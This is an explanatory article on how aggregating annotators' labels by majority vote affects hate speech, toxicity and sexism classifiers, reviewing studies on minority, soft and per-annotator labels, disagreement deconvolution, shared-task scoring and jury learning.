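When annotators are outvoted in a dataset, the effect on the model may not be proportionate. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, measured how labels affect predictions in two datasets of sexist posts. The first has about 5,700 tweets with five labels each. The second has 20,000 posts from Gab and Reddit, each with three labels and an expert's decision.

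They made several versions of each dataset. One used the majority label, and another used what they call minority aggregation, which keeps the label that the fewest annotators chose. The two versions are identical wherever everyone agreed. For the second dataset, they also made a version with the expert's labels. They then trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on each version and counted how often the models' predictions for held-out posts were "sexist". For the tweets, the shares were:

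| | Majority labels | Minority labels | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in the test data | 31.5% | 34.3% | 2.9 |
| BERT's predictions | 31.5% | 43.4% | 11.9 |
| RoBERTa's predictions | 28.3% | 48.6% | 20.3 |

(For BERT, the paper prints a gap of 9.9 points, which doesn't match its own shares. One of the figures must be a misprint.)

Pandya and colleagues conclude that models can amplify the bias that voting introduces. The gap does grow, but mostly because the models trained on minority labels predict "sexist" too often, by 9 points for BERT and 14 for RoBERTa. When trained on majority labels, RoBERTa underpredicts "sexist" by 3 points and BERT does not underpredict it. This dataset therefore provides only weak evidence that training on majority labels removes further dissent.

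Minority labels are also confusing to learn. If four of five annotators call a tweet sexist, its minority label is "not sexist", but if all five do, its label is "sexist". When minority labels replaced majority ones, the F1 score fell from 83 to 69 for BERT and from 84 to 68 for RoBERTa. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.

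Some annotators were outvoted for calling a tweet sexist, and others for saying it was not. All five annotators agreed on 66 percent of the tweets. Because the overall share of "sexist" labels differs by only 2.9 points, the remaining tweets must divide almost evenly between the two kinds of disagreement. On about 18 percent of all tweets, at least one annotator saw sexism that the majority did not, and on about 16 percent, at least one saw none where the majority did.

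The second dataset gives clearer evidence that models predict some labels less often than the majority vote assigns them. In the majority labels, 24.4 percent of the posts are sexist, compared with 22.6 percent in the predictions of BERT and 19.5 percent in those of RoBERTa, both trained on those labels. The dataset also sorts sexist posts into eleven types, and the models underpredict the rarer types much more. Condescending explanations and unwelcome advice make up 3.3 percent of the majority labels but only 0.15 percent of each model's predictions. Support for mistreating individual women falls from 2.8 percent to 0.8 percent for BERT and 0.7 percent for RoBERTa.

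Always returning the most probable label would have this effect, since a rare type is seldom the most likely one for any post. Pandya and colleagues suspect a simpler cause, too few training examples of the rare types, and they consider the amplification less obvious in this dataset. Both models were poor at choosing among the eleven types, with F1 scores below 30 when trained on majority labels.

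The types also show that outvoted annotators don't always disagree with the majority. In one post, the writer jokes that a woman who drove at full speed into a garage door must be good at stunt work. The majority labeled the post "descriptive attack", and the minority labeled it "backhanded compliment". Both labels fit, but each annotator could choose only one.

### Scoring a classifier against individual people

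Developers usually train and test a classifier on majority labels. A classifier that reproduces every majority label then gets a perfect score, however many annotators disagree with it. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to score classifiers against individual annotators instead.

Their main example is a dataset of 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, with four to ten annotators per comment. Classifiers on this dataset are usually scored by ROC AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher toxicity score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best published model scored 0.95 when the majority label decided which comments counted as toxic.

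Gordon and colleagues compare the model with each annotator's primary label, the one that person would give most often if they labeled the same comment many times without remembering their earlier answers. Scoring the model against every individual label would also penalize it for annotators' slips.

To find out how often labels differ from primary labels, they use comments that the same person labeled more than once. Let p be the chance that a label is a slip in this sense. If someone labels a comment twice, the two labels differ when exactly one is a slip, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). If r is the share of repeated labels that differ, then

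p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Nobody labeled every comment repeatedly, so the method groups comments by how evenly annotators split on them and calculates one p for each group. Among comments where 55 to 60 percent of annotators gave the same label, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1 percent of the time, so p is 0.176 for that group.

The next step removes the slips from the vote. If a share t of annotators have "toxic" as their primary label, the share of "toxic" labels will be t(1 − p) + (1 − t)p, since some come from slips by the other side. Solving for t gives

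t = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

For a comment with six "toxic" votes and four "not toxic" ones, t is 0.424 / 0.648, or about 0.65. The correction reduces dissent from 40 to 35 percent. If the minority's share is smaller than p, the method counts every minority vote as a slip and sets dissent to zero.

Finally, the method draws about ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and scores the classifier against each. A prediction of "toxic" for the six-to-four comment would match about 65 percent of those labels.

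A hypothetical classifier that always returned the correct majority label had an AUC of 0.73 against these labels. The paper's headline claim that performance on the task drops from 0.95 to 0.73 takes its second figure from this classifier and its first from a different one. The AUC of a neural network that the researchers trained on the dataset fell by a similar amount, from 0.973 to 0.726.

The hypothetical classifier's recall, the share of annotators' "toxic" judgments that it matches, was 49 percent. Even after the correction for slips, slightly more than half of those judgments were about comments that the majority had labeled "not toxic". Measured against majority labels, the same classifier would have a recall of 100 percent.

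The researchers repeated the exercise on four other tasks. Each row shows how a classifier that always returns the majority label scores against individual annotators:

| Task | Measure | Against all labels | After removing slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | ROC AUC | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
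| Objects in images | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meanings of words in sentences | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The majority label represents almost all annotators on word meanings, and the standard score is reliable there, but on toxicity and credibility the majority label leaves out a large share of annotators.

Gordon and colleagues describe these figures as the best that any classifier could achieve. That is right for accuracy, but AUC depends on how a classifier ranks comments, so one that outputs probabilities can score higher than one that outputs only yes or no. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of comments that 0, 40 and 80 percent of annotators call toxic. Returning the majority label gives an AUC of 0.78 against individual labels, while ranking comments by the share of annotators who call them toxic gives 0.87. Part of the fall to 0.73 therefore comes from reducing the prediction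 to a single label. The researchers chose that comparison because a website must eventually remove a comment or leave it up.

Adjusting the score also doesn't by itself encourage developers to serve dissenting annotators. The researchers warn that developers can still improve an adjusted score most easily by predicting correctly for the largest group. Their method does show developers how many people a yes-or-no classifier fails.

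### Whether dissent is carelessness

One argument for majority labels is that many dissenting votes are mistakes. If only one annotator labels an ordinary comment "toxic", that vote may be an error and the majority label correct.

In the Jigsaw data, the estimated chance of a slip averages 12 percent. Yet removing slips raises the majority classifier's AUC only from 0.697 to 0.734, about an eighth of the way to a perfect score of 1. If most dissent were inconsistency of this kind, the AUC would have risen much closer to 1.

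The correction may be too small, however. Gordon and colleagues checked it on 577 comments that at least one person had labeled three or more times, taking that person's most frequent label as the primary one. The method moved the AUC only 35.5 percent of the way from the uncorrected value to the value calculated from these primary labels. If it undercorrected by the same proportion on the full dataset, the correct AUC would be about 0.80. A second way of estimating slips, which predicts each annotator's labels from those of similar annotators, gives 0.806. Even then, carelessness would explain only about a third of the shortfall.

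Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, studied natural language inference, a task in which annotators read one sentence and judge whether a second is likely to be true. The researchers took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and asked 50 people to rate each pair on a sliding scale from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable annotators and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 judgments each.

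They reasoned that if disagreement were only noise, the judgments should form a single bell curve around the true answer. For each pair, they held back ten judgments and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could combine several. Where the second model used more than one curve, it usually predicted the held-back judgments better, so the additional groups of opinion were not an accident of which judgments were used for fitting.

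For 20 percent of the pairs, a second curve had a weight of more than 0.2. People disagreed, for example, about whether swatting something necessarily means using force. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found a consensus around one answer for most pairs, which supports using majority labels for many items, but a substantial minority of items have no single answer. People may well disagree more often about toxicity than about these pairs, but this experiment didn't test that.

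They also tested whether people disagreed because isolated sentences lacked context. In this experiment, annotators saw a pair of words, the sentences containing them, or a whole paragraph. The variance of their judgments rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Reading a long passage takes more effort, which could explain some of the increase. But evidence for a second group of opinions also increased between words and sentences, and fatigue would be more likely to scatter the answers than to divide them into two groups.

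Pandya and colleagues drew 100 contested posts from each of their two sexism datasets and asked an expert whether each disagreement was valid, meaning that someone could explain and justify it. The expert accepted 69 percent of the disagreements about tweets and 76 percent in the other dataset. GPT-3.5's labels matched the expert's judgments 87 percent of the time. The test is generous, since a careless annotator can pick a defensible label by accident. Even so, the expert rejected about a quarter to a third of the disagreements, so keeping every vote also keeps many mistakes.

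A consistent label can be a mistake too. Oesterling and colleagues found annotators who called a conversation unsafe whenever the user wrote something harmful, even if the chatbot responded safely. The instructions asked only about the chatbot's response. These annotators would probably give the same labels if asked again, so the disagreement deconvolution would count the labels as stable opinions. Other annotators dissented because the instructions didn't make clear whether a chatbot may change the subject instead of refusing. Clearer instructions would fix the first problem, but the second requires someone to decide what the rule should be.

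### What three labels cannot show

Many datasets have only three labels per item, which is usually too few to tell whether a dissenting vote is a slip or an opinion that many people share. Suppose everyone would call a comment acceptable on reflection, but each label has a 12 percent chance of being a slip, the Jigsaw average. Three annotators would still split two to one 32 percent of the time. If the population were instead divided 70 to 30 and nobody slipped, they would split two to one 63 percent of the time, only about twice as often.

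A unanimous vote can also hide disagreement. Three people drawn from the 70–30 population all agree 37 percent of the time, so more than a third of these comments would look uncontested. The correction for slips cannot recover this dissent because it leaves unanimous comments unchanged. It also gives every two-to-one comment in a group the same corrected split, whether half the population shares the dissenting annotator's view or nobody else does.

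If 30 percent of annotators would choose a label, an estimate of that share has a standard error of 26 percentage points with three annotators and about 6 with fifty. The majority label can also change with a larger panel. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski divided their sliding scale into categories and took the majority answer, it matched the original datasets' labels for only 65 to 79 percent of the pairs. Some of that mismatch may come from the different answer format, since the original annotators chose from fixed categories.

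Three labels per item can still reveal a lot about the annotators if the dataset records who gave each label. In the Gab Hate Corpus, annotators labeled an average of about 4,800 posts each. If one of them repeatedly objects to a kind of post that the others accept, carelessness is unlikely to be the reason, although no single post could show this. The dataset's creators would need more annotators to learn how many people outside the panel share the objection. They would also need some of the same annotators to label a particular post again to distinguish slips from settled opinions about it.

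## Hate speech and sexism classifiers trained on majority, soft and individual labels

When a dataset records who gave each label, developers can also train a model on each annotator's judgments. This should preserve the dissent that majority labels leave out. Experiments on hate speech and sexism have found only a modest benefit, partly because researchers often combine the predictions into one label and score it against the majority label.

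### One output for each annotator

Davani and colleagues tested their three per-annotator designs on the Gab Hate Corpus. The ensemble is 18 separate classifiers, the multi-label model is a single classifier with 18 outputs, and the multi-task model has a small final layer, or head, for each annotator. For each post, the researchers compared the majority vote of the 18 predictions with the majority label from the people, usually three, who had read the post.

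| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Posts called hateful, per 100 in the majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 | 139 |
| Ensemble | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 | 72 |
| Multi-label | 66.0 | 50.2 | 56.9 | 76 |
| Multi-task | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 102 |

Precision is the share of the posts a model labeled hateful that the majority of annotators also labeled hateful. The last column is recall divided by precision.

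The multi-task model predicted the majority label better than a classifier trained on majority labels, and it took only slightly longer to train (22 minutes against 20.5). The ensemble took 158 minutes and did worst, probably because each of its classifiers learned from only one person's labels.

The vote removed dissent from the ensemble's predictions. For the annotators who had read each post, the ensemble predicted almost exactly as many "hate" labels as they gave. But when all 18 predictions were put to a vote, it called only 72 posts hateful for every 100 in the majority labels. The size of the panel may explain some of this. If 40 percent of annotators consider a post hateful, three random annotators will produce a "hate" majority 35 percent of the time, but a vote of all 18 never will. The vote also gives equal weight to classifiers for annotators with few labels, which may rarely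 predict the less common label.

The multi-task model loses dissent in the same way on the post asking whether the Democrats are guilty of treason. A quarter of the post's annotators labeled it hate speech, and seven of the model's 18 heads predicted that label. Taking the majority vote of the heads reduced the predicted dissent from 39 percent to zero.

The classifier trained on majority labels marked 39 percent more posts as hateful than the majority of annotators did, so training on majority labels doesn't always suppress the rarer label.

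Davani and colleagues also compared each head's predictions with its own annotator's labels, and the multi-task model had the highest F1 score, 63.2. They did not score the majority-trained classifier this way, so the experiment doesn't show how much better the heads predict individual annotators than a single prediction for everybody would.

The other six tasks were to detect the six emotions in the dataset with 82 annotators. The multi-task model predicted the majority label better than the ordinary classifier for joy and sadness, and worse for the other four. Emotions were rare in this dataset (annotators found fear in only 1.6 percent of posts), and some heads had no positive examples. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the multi-task model did better on four of the six. The scores largely overlapped across repeated runs, so the two kinds of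 training look about equally good at predicting majority labels for emotions.

Per-annotator models had a clearer advantage in estimating disagreement. If a heads predict "hate" and b predict "not hate", the variance of their predictions is

variance = ab / (a + b)²

This variance is zero when all the heads agree and 0.25 when they divide evenly. The treason post scores 0.24, so a website could send it to a human moderator even though the vote is "not hate". On the Gab posts, the variance correlated better with the annotators' actual disagreement than two standard measures of a single classifier's uncertainty did. The same was true for all six emotions, except joy in the full dataset.

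The correlation on the Gab posts was still only about 0.47. Davani and colleagues also trained a model to predict the amount of disagreement directly, and it did about as well, so a developer who only wants to know which posts are contested may not need separate heads.

### Three classifiers on HateXplain

HateXplain is a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three annotators labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained three BERT classifiers on it. One learned the majority labels, another learned soft labels, and the third had 106 heads, one for each annotator with at least 50 training posts.

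The annotators disagreed about 48.7 percent of the training posts. For 42.6 percent of the contested posts in the test data, annotators disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues call these posts boundary cases.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Per-annotator heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
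| Accuracy, contested posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Contested posts where the model matched a dissenting annotator | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |
| Average confidence when wrong on boundary cases | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that neither soft labels nor separate heads recover what majority voting discards, and that researchers have to fix the problem before training, by changing how they recruit annotators and what they ask them. They recommend recruiting annotators from the communities that the posts target and asking them to rate harm on a graded scale instead of using separate "hateful" and "offensive" labels.

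Their accuracy figures don't support that conclusion, because they measure only how often a model's most probable label matches the majority label. If the soft-label model had learned every two-to-one split perfectly, it would give the majority label a probability of 0.67 and the dissenting label 0.33 on each contested post. Its most probable label would always be the majority label, so its accuracy would be 100 percent and it would never match a dissenting annotator. By this measure it would represent dissent worse than all three real models, even though its probabilities would reflect every dissenting vote.

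A match with a dissenting annotator is therefore just one kind of error in predicting the majority. The paper describes the models as strongly aligned with the majority because about 70 percent of their predictions on contested posts match it, but its table gives 54.5 to 57.9 percent. If all these posts split two to one, the 12 to 15 percent of predictions that match neither the majority nor the dissenter must be labels that none of the three annotators chose. About two-thirds of the predictions that match at least one annotator match the majority, which is the proportion that picking one of the three annotators at random would give.

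Even a model that predicted exactly how people divide would be more accurate on unanimous posts than on contested ones. In the earlier example, 70 percent of annotators call each comment acceptable, 30 percent call it toxic, and three random annotators label each one. The best single answer is always "acceptable". That matches the majority label 92.7 percent of the time when all three annotators agree, and 70 percent of the time when they split two to one. The model's accuracy would differ by almost 23 percentage points between the two groups, although every comment divides the population in the same way. With so few annotators, whether a comment is "unanimous" or "contested" depends partly on luck, and the majority label is less predictable in the contested group.

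The gap was 22.2 points for the HateXplain classifier trained on majority labels. The close match is a coincidence, since real posts divide people in different ways and HateXplain has three labels. But a gap of this size can arise without any defect in training.

High confidence on errors is also ambiguous. A model that correctly gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.70 will be wrong with a confidence of 0.70 whenever the panel votes "toxic". Judging whether a model is overconfident therefore requires looking at its correct predictions too. The fall in confidence from 0.710 to 0.648 when soft labels replace majority labels is in the expected direction, though, because majority voting inflates the more common label's share of the training data, while log loss on soft labels recovers the true split.

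The researchers would have to compare the models' probabilities with the annotators' votes to find out whether soft labels preserved dissent. The study does show that changing the training target made almost no difference to which label received the highest probability. That matters to a website that must either remove a post or leave it up. The evidence comes from a workshop paper that tested one kind of model on one dataset.

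Muhumuza and colleagues also have some evidence that the disagreements weren't misreadings. HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. For each pair of annotators on a boundary case, the researchers divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. Pairs who chose different labels had an average overlap of 0.586, compared with 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one. People who misread a post would probably highlight different words. But a careless annotator can notice the same slur as everyone else, so the overlap is weaker evidence that people chose their labels thoughtfully.

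### Averaging the heads

The 106-head model was trained on individual labels, but Muhumuza and colleagues averaged the heads' probabilities before choosing a label. Suppose that, for one post, 70 of 100 heads assign a probability of 0.9 to "offensive" and 0.1 to "hateful", and the other 30 assign the reverse. The average for "offensive" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so the model outputs "offensive", and the label does not show that 30 heads predicted "hateful". The researchers acknowledge that averaging can remove minority predictions even if individual heads have learned them.

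They attribute the averaging to Davani and colleagues, but Davani and colleagues took a majority vote of the heads. The two methods can give different answers. If 60 heads give "offensive" a probability of 0.55 and 40 give "hateful" 0.95, the vote returns "offensive", but the average probability of "hateful" is 0.65. Averaging can therefore let a confident minority determine the label, though it still produces one label for everybody.

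Averaging may also have affected which labels the model returned. On contested posts that the majority called offensive, the per-annotator model matched the majority label only 24.5 percent of the time, compared with 45.4 percent for the classifier trained on majority labels. On contested posts that the majority called normal, the paper's other figures imply that the per-annotator model was more accurate, at about 71 percent compared with 57 percent. "Offensive" was the least common majority label in the test data and "normal" the most common. Heads with few training posts may have defaulted to the more common labels, just as an estimate for an annotator with few labels stays close to the group average.

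A developer can avoid this second round of aggregation by counting the heads' answers and reporting the split, or by choosing which annotators' heads to count, as in jury learning. A developer can also compare each head's predictions with its own annotator's labels. Muhumuza and colleagues report none of these results, so their evaluation covers only one way of combining the heads.

### Soft labels on Arabic comments

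In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) compared predictions with the annotators' votes. Their dataset, MuDAS, contains 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labeled every comment in that dialect as sexist or not sexist, and the annotators disagreed on 34.1 percent of the comments.

Probably few of these disagreements were slips. When the annotators saw 96 comments a second time, they repeated their earlier label 93.4 percent of the time on average. Under the disagreement deconvolution's formula, this implies a slip rate of about 3 percent. At that rate, three people with identical views would split on only about 10 percent of comments. But some annotators may have remembered their first answer, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

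The researchers trained two Arabic language models, MARBERT and AraBERT, on majority, soft and individual labels. They measured the Manhattan distance between the predicted and actual shares of "sexist" votes:

distance = 2 × |actual share − predicted share|

The distance ranges from 0 to 2. If one of three annotators called a comment sexist, a predicted share of zero gives a distance of 0.67. For the models trained on majority or soft labels, the predicted share is the probability of "sexist". For the per-annotator models, it is the number of heads that predict "sexist" divided by three, so it reflects disagreement between the heads.

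The table shows the change in distance compared with the same model trained on majority labels. Negative numbers mean that predictions moved closer to the annotators. These models were trained and tested on all three dialects together.

| Model and training labels | Contested comments | Unanimous comments | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARBERT, soft | −0.258 | +0.104 | −0.007 |
| AraBERT, soft | −0.214 | +0.078 | −0.011 |
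| MARBERT, individual | −0.086 | +0.004 | −0.024 |
| AraBERT, individual | −0.023 | −0.006 | −0.012 |

Training on soft labels moved predictions much closer to the votes on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. More than two-thirds of the test comments were unanimous, so these effects almost canceled out, and none of the changes across all comments was clearly different from zero. The same trade-off appeared in most of the tests on single dialects, but MARBERT showed the reverse on Egyptian comments. Individual labels had smaller and less consistent effects, though they moved both models' predictions further from the votes on contested Saudi and Egyptian comments.

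Neither method made the models noticeably better or worse at predicting the majority label. Their average F1 score across the two labels was 0.765 when they were trained on majority labels and 0.774 with each of the other two methods.

We would expect this trade-off from a model that has learned the right average but can't distinguish contested comments from uncontested ones. Suppose ten comments have the same features, so the model gives them all the same prediction. All three annotators called seven of them sexist, and only two annotators called each of the others sexist. A model trained on soft labels should learn the average share of "sexist" votes, which is 0.90. One trained on majority labels should learn 1.00, since the majority label is "sexist" for all ten comments.

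| Predicted share of "sexist" votes | Distance, contested | Distance, unanimous | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

The prediction of 0.90 matches the overall amount of dissent, but its average distance is worse. Manhattan distance is based on absolute error, which is lowest on average when the prediction is the median. Most of these comments were unanimous, so the median share is 1.00. A model can therefore score better by predicting no dissent. The average distance barely changes in the MuDAS results, but the predicted amount of dissent may still have improved.

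Log loss would favor 0.90 here. Bazaid and Zubiaga avoided it as a main measure because some of the models they tested could predict only 0, 1, 2 or 3 votes. Predicting zero votes for a comment with one "sexist" vote gives an infinite log loss, and any cap on the penalty is arbitrary.

### Finding the contested comments

Bazaid and Zubiaga tested whether the models could identify contested comments. They treated a model's prediction as "contested" if its predicted share, multiplied by three and rounded, came to one or two votes. On the combined test set, labeling every comment "contested" gives an F1 score of 0.470. MARBERT trained on soft labels scored 0.489, but it marked 49 percent of the comments as contested when only 31 percent were. AraBERT scored 0.455 with soft labels, and both per-annotator models did worse.

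A second test ranked comments by how close the predicted share was to one half, and used ROC AUC to measure how well the ranking placed contested comments above unanimous ones. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.600. Soft labels raised MARBERT's score from 0.602 to 0.641 and AraBERT's from 0.615 to 0.647. The best score on any test set was 0.672, which is too low for a website to rely on to choose comments for human review.

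This result looks less encouraging than the one on the Gab posts, though the two aren't directly comparable. Training on individual labels improved the ranking over majority labels in six of MuDAS's eight comparisons, which is consistent with the earlier finding. The task may also be harder in MuDAS. The multi-task model on the Gab data was almost always certain when it correctly called a post "not hate", so it could find many uncontested posts by recognizing harmless ones. Bazaid and Zubiaga collected comments from videos about marriage, dress and similar topics and deliberately included more that seemed likely to be sexist, so a model has to distinguish comments people disagree about from ones everybody considers sexist.

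The researchers also gave the comments to GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. Its answers were closer to the votes when the researchers asked how many of the three annotators would call a comment sexist (an average distance of 0.398) than when they asked for a yes or no (0.467). But its answers ranked contested comments no better than the word-frequency classifier, scoring 0.601.

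GPT-5.6 Terra's yes-or-no answers also matched some annotators more often than others. On the Moroccan comments, two annotators called more than half the comments sexist, and GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with them 83 and 84.5 percent of the time. It agreed with the third, who called 35 percent sexist, only 73 percent of the time. Each trained model's agreement with the three annotators varied by no more than three percentage points.

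Some of its disagreements with the majority label didn't match any annotator's label. Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 comments that it wrongly called sexist while both trained models matched the majority. Of these, 35 gave religious or modesty advice, such as a comment telling a woman that the hijab is an obligation. All three annotators had called 23 of the 35 not sexist. A model can therefore disagree often with the majority label without reproducing the disagreement among the annotators.

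### Rankings in shared tasks

In a shared task, where organizers rank many teams' systems on the same data, the choice between hard and soft scoring can change which system wins. Suppose four of six annotators call a tweet sexist. A system that gives "sexist" a probability of 0.99 is correct under hard scoring, but its Manhattan distance from the votes is 0.65. A system that gives it 0.48 is wrong under hard scoring but closer to the votes, at a distance of 0.37.

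The 2023 edition of EXIST, a shared task on sexism in English and Spanish tweets, used both hard and soft scoring. Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2023) report in *Overview of EXIST 2023* that six annotators, chosen to vary in gender and age, labeled each tweet. The 28 teams submitted 232 sets of predictions. Bazaid and Zubiaga report that the team ranked first under hard scoring ranked only 14th to 16th under soft scoring. When the organizers scored single-label predictions against the distribution of votes, the best result for identifying sexist tweets was 57.3, compared with 64.2 for the best system that submitted probabilities. Part of that difference comes from the format, because a single label cannot match a split vote.

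Learning With Disagreements, a series of shared tasks that began in 2021, has gradually moved away from hard scoring. Its second edition, in 2023, scored systems by both F1 and cross-entropy. It covered only subjective tasks such as detecting offensive language, for which *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) calls training on aggregated labels "obviously inappropriate". That claim is too strong for a developer who only wants to predict the majority label, since training on majority labels did about as well as the alternatives on HateXplain and MuDAS.

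The third edition has no hard ranking. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe two tasks in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, on datasets covering sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and inference. In the first, systems predict the distribution of labels for each item. The organizers replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan distance for categories and Wasserstein distance for ratings, citing research that found cross-entropy behaves counterintuitively. Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. In one example, four people rated a reply's sarcasm 1, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 6. Predicting 1 for everybody gives a distance of 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.75, while predicting 6 for everybody gives a much larger distance.

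In the second task, systems predict each annotator's own label. For datasets with categorical labels, the score is the share of labels a system gets wrong, or a variant that allows several labels per item. This scoring again rewards giving the modal answer whenever a system can't tell the annotators apart.

Several teams built their entries for the first task from their predictions for individual annotators. Suppose annotators split 70 to 30 on an item and a system predicts the more common label for all of them. Its predicted labels then form a distribution of 100 to 0, which is a Manhattan distance of 0.6 from the real votes. Drawing each annotator's label at random with 70 to 30 odds would bring the distance close to zero on a large enough panel, but it would cause more errors in the second task. A team entering both tasks would therefore do better to average the annotators' predicted probabilities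 for the first task and submit each annotator's most probable label for the second.

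## Jury learning: predicting each annotator and choosing who counts

The developer of a model that predicts every annotator separately has to decide which annotators' predicted labels count. Most of the experiments on hate speech and sexism counted them all equally. In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, the developer makes this choice explicitly by describing who should decide, such as six women and six men. The system then predicts how a jury of annotators who fit the description would rate a comment.

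If a model predicts only that 40 percent of annotators would call a comment toxic, the developers of a website for LGBTQ people don't know whether the 40 percent includes most of the LGBTQ annotators. They could collect new labels from LGBTQ people, but that is expensive, and developers often don't know in advance that a group disagrees.

### Predicting one annotator's rating

Gordon and colleagues used a dataset of 107,620 social media comments. Five annotators rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 annotators also gave their gender, race, age, education and politics, and said whether they were parents and whether religion was important to them. Most rated about 20 comments. If ratings of 1 or more count as "toxic", two annotators who read the same comment disagree 35.9 percent of the time.

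The task resembles recommending films, where a service predicts a viewer's opinion from that person's other ratings and those of similar viewers. Unlike most films, a new comment has no ratings yet, so the model has to work from its text.

It combines three kinds of embedding:

- The content embedding represents the comment. It comes from BERTweet, a language model trained on tweets.
- Group embeddings represent the annotator's gender, race, politics and so on. Everyone in a group shares the same one, so the model can use all of the group's labels.
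- The annotator embedding belongs to one person and captures how that person differs from their groups.

A Deep and Cross Network, a design from recommender systems, combines these inputs. Its cross layers multiply features together, so the model could learn that an annotator's religion matters more when a comment is about a church. Its deep layers are ordinary neural network layers that can learn less regular patterns. The network outputs a single number, the annotator's predicted rating.

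The researchers trained the model to minimize squared error. They trained all the parts together for two passes through the data. They then froze BERTweet, because models like it soon start to memorize their training data, and trained the rest for eight more passes.

### From twelve predictions to a verdict

The developer fills twelve seats, the usual size of an American jury, with descriptions such as "Black woman" or "conservative". For each comment, the system then does the following:

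1. It draws annotators at random who fit the seats.
2. It predicts each juror's rating and takes the mean. With yes-or-no labels, it takes a majority vote instead.
3. It repeats this with many other juries of the same composition. The researchers used 100.
4. It returns the median of the juries' results as the verdict.

Taking the median limits the effect of a few badly predicted jurors, but it can't correct an error that affects most of them. The jury's composition can also depend on the comment. In one example, six of the twelve seats go to women if a tweet contains "#metoo".

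The system can also find a counterfactual jury, the smallest change in composition that would reverse the verdict. It looks for a new allocation of the twelve seats that crosses the threshold and minimizes

the sum over all groups of (current seats − new seats)²

Suppose women's predicted ratings of a comment average 1.6, men's average 0.6, and the website removes a comment if the jury's average rating is above 1. A jury of three women and nine men averages 0.85, so the comment stays up. With four women the average is 0.93, and with five it is 1.02. The smallest change that would remove the comment is therefore to give two of the men's seats to women.

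A verdict still reduces the jurors' votes to one answer. Suppose the system predicted every annotator's vote correctly, and 30 percent of the people eligible for each seat would vote "toxic". On average, 30 percent of the jurors' votes would be "toxic". But at least seven of the twelve jurors would vote that way in only 4 percent of juries (another 8 percent would tie), and the median jury would return "not toxic". The system reports the jurors' votes, the share of juries and the median jury's verdict, but only the jurors' votes preserve the amount of dissent. The share of juries exaggerates the majority. In the sample output Gordon and colleagues print, 8 of 12 jurors vote "toxic", as do 85 percent of the juries.

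Even the jurors' votes can mislead if the model can't tell people apart. In the earlier example, where 70 percent of annotators rate a comment 0 and 30 percent rate it 4, a model trained on squared error predicts 1.2 for every juror. If the display counts every prediction of at least 1 as a "toxic" vote, it shows a unanimous jury, although only three or four of the twelve would object. Here, the loss of variation replaces the majority's answer with the minority's.

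### How accurate the predictions are

The researchers tested the model on 24,545 ratings of 5,000 new comments. They compared it with a BERTweet classifier that makes one prediction per comment for everybody. Their measure was mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings:

| Annotators | One prediction for everybody | Jury learning |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
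| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The ordinary classifier's error was 35 percent higher for Black annotators than for Asian annotators. With jury learning, the difference was 5 percent. (The counts of men and women in the test add up to 13,062, but the test had only 11,262 annotators, so some people must appear under both headings.)

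A version without the annotator embedding, whose only information about annotators was their groups, had an error of 0.81. Group membership therefore accounts for 0.09 of the 0.29 improvement, and information about the individual accounts for the other 0.20.

Some of that 0.20 may reflect only how strict each person is. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work where raising or lowering a classifier's scores by a fixed amount for each annotator made it far more accurate for individuals. The classifier in their comparison lacks this correction, so we can't tell from the result how much their model learned about reactions that a fixed adjustment can't predict, such as a generally tolerant annotator objecting to one particular kind of comment.

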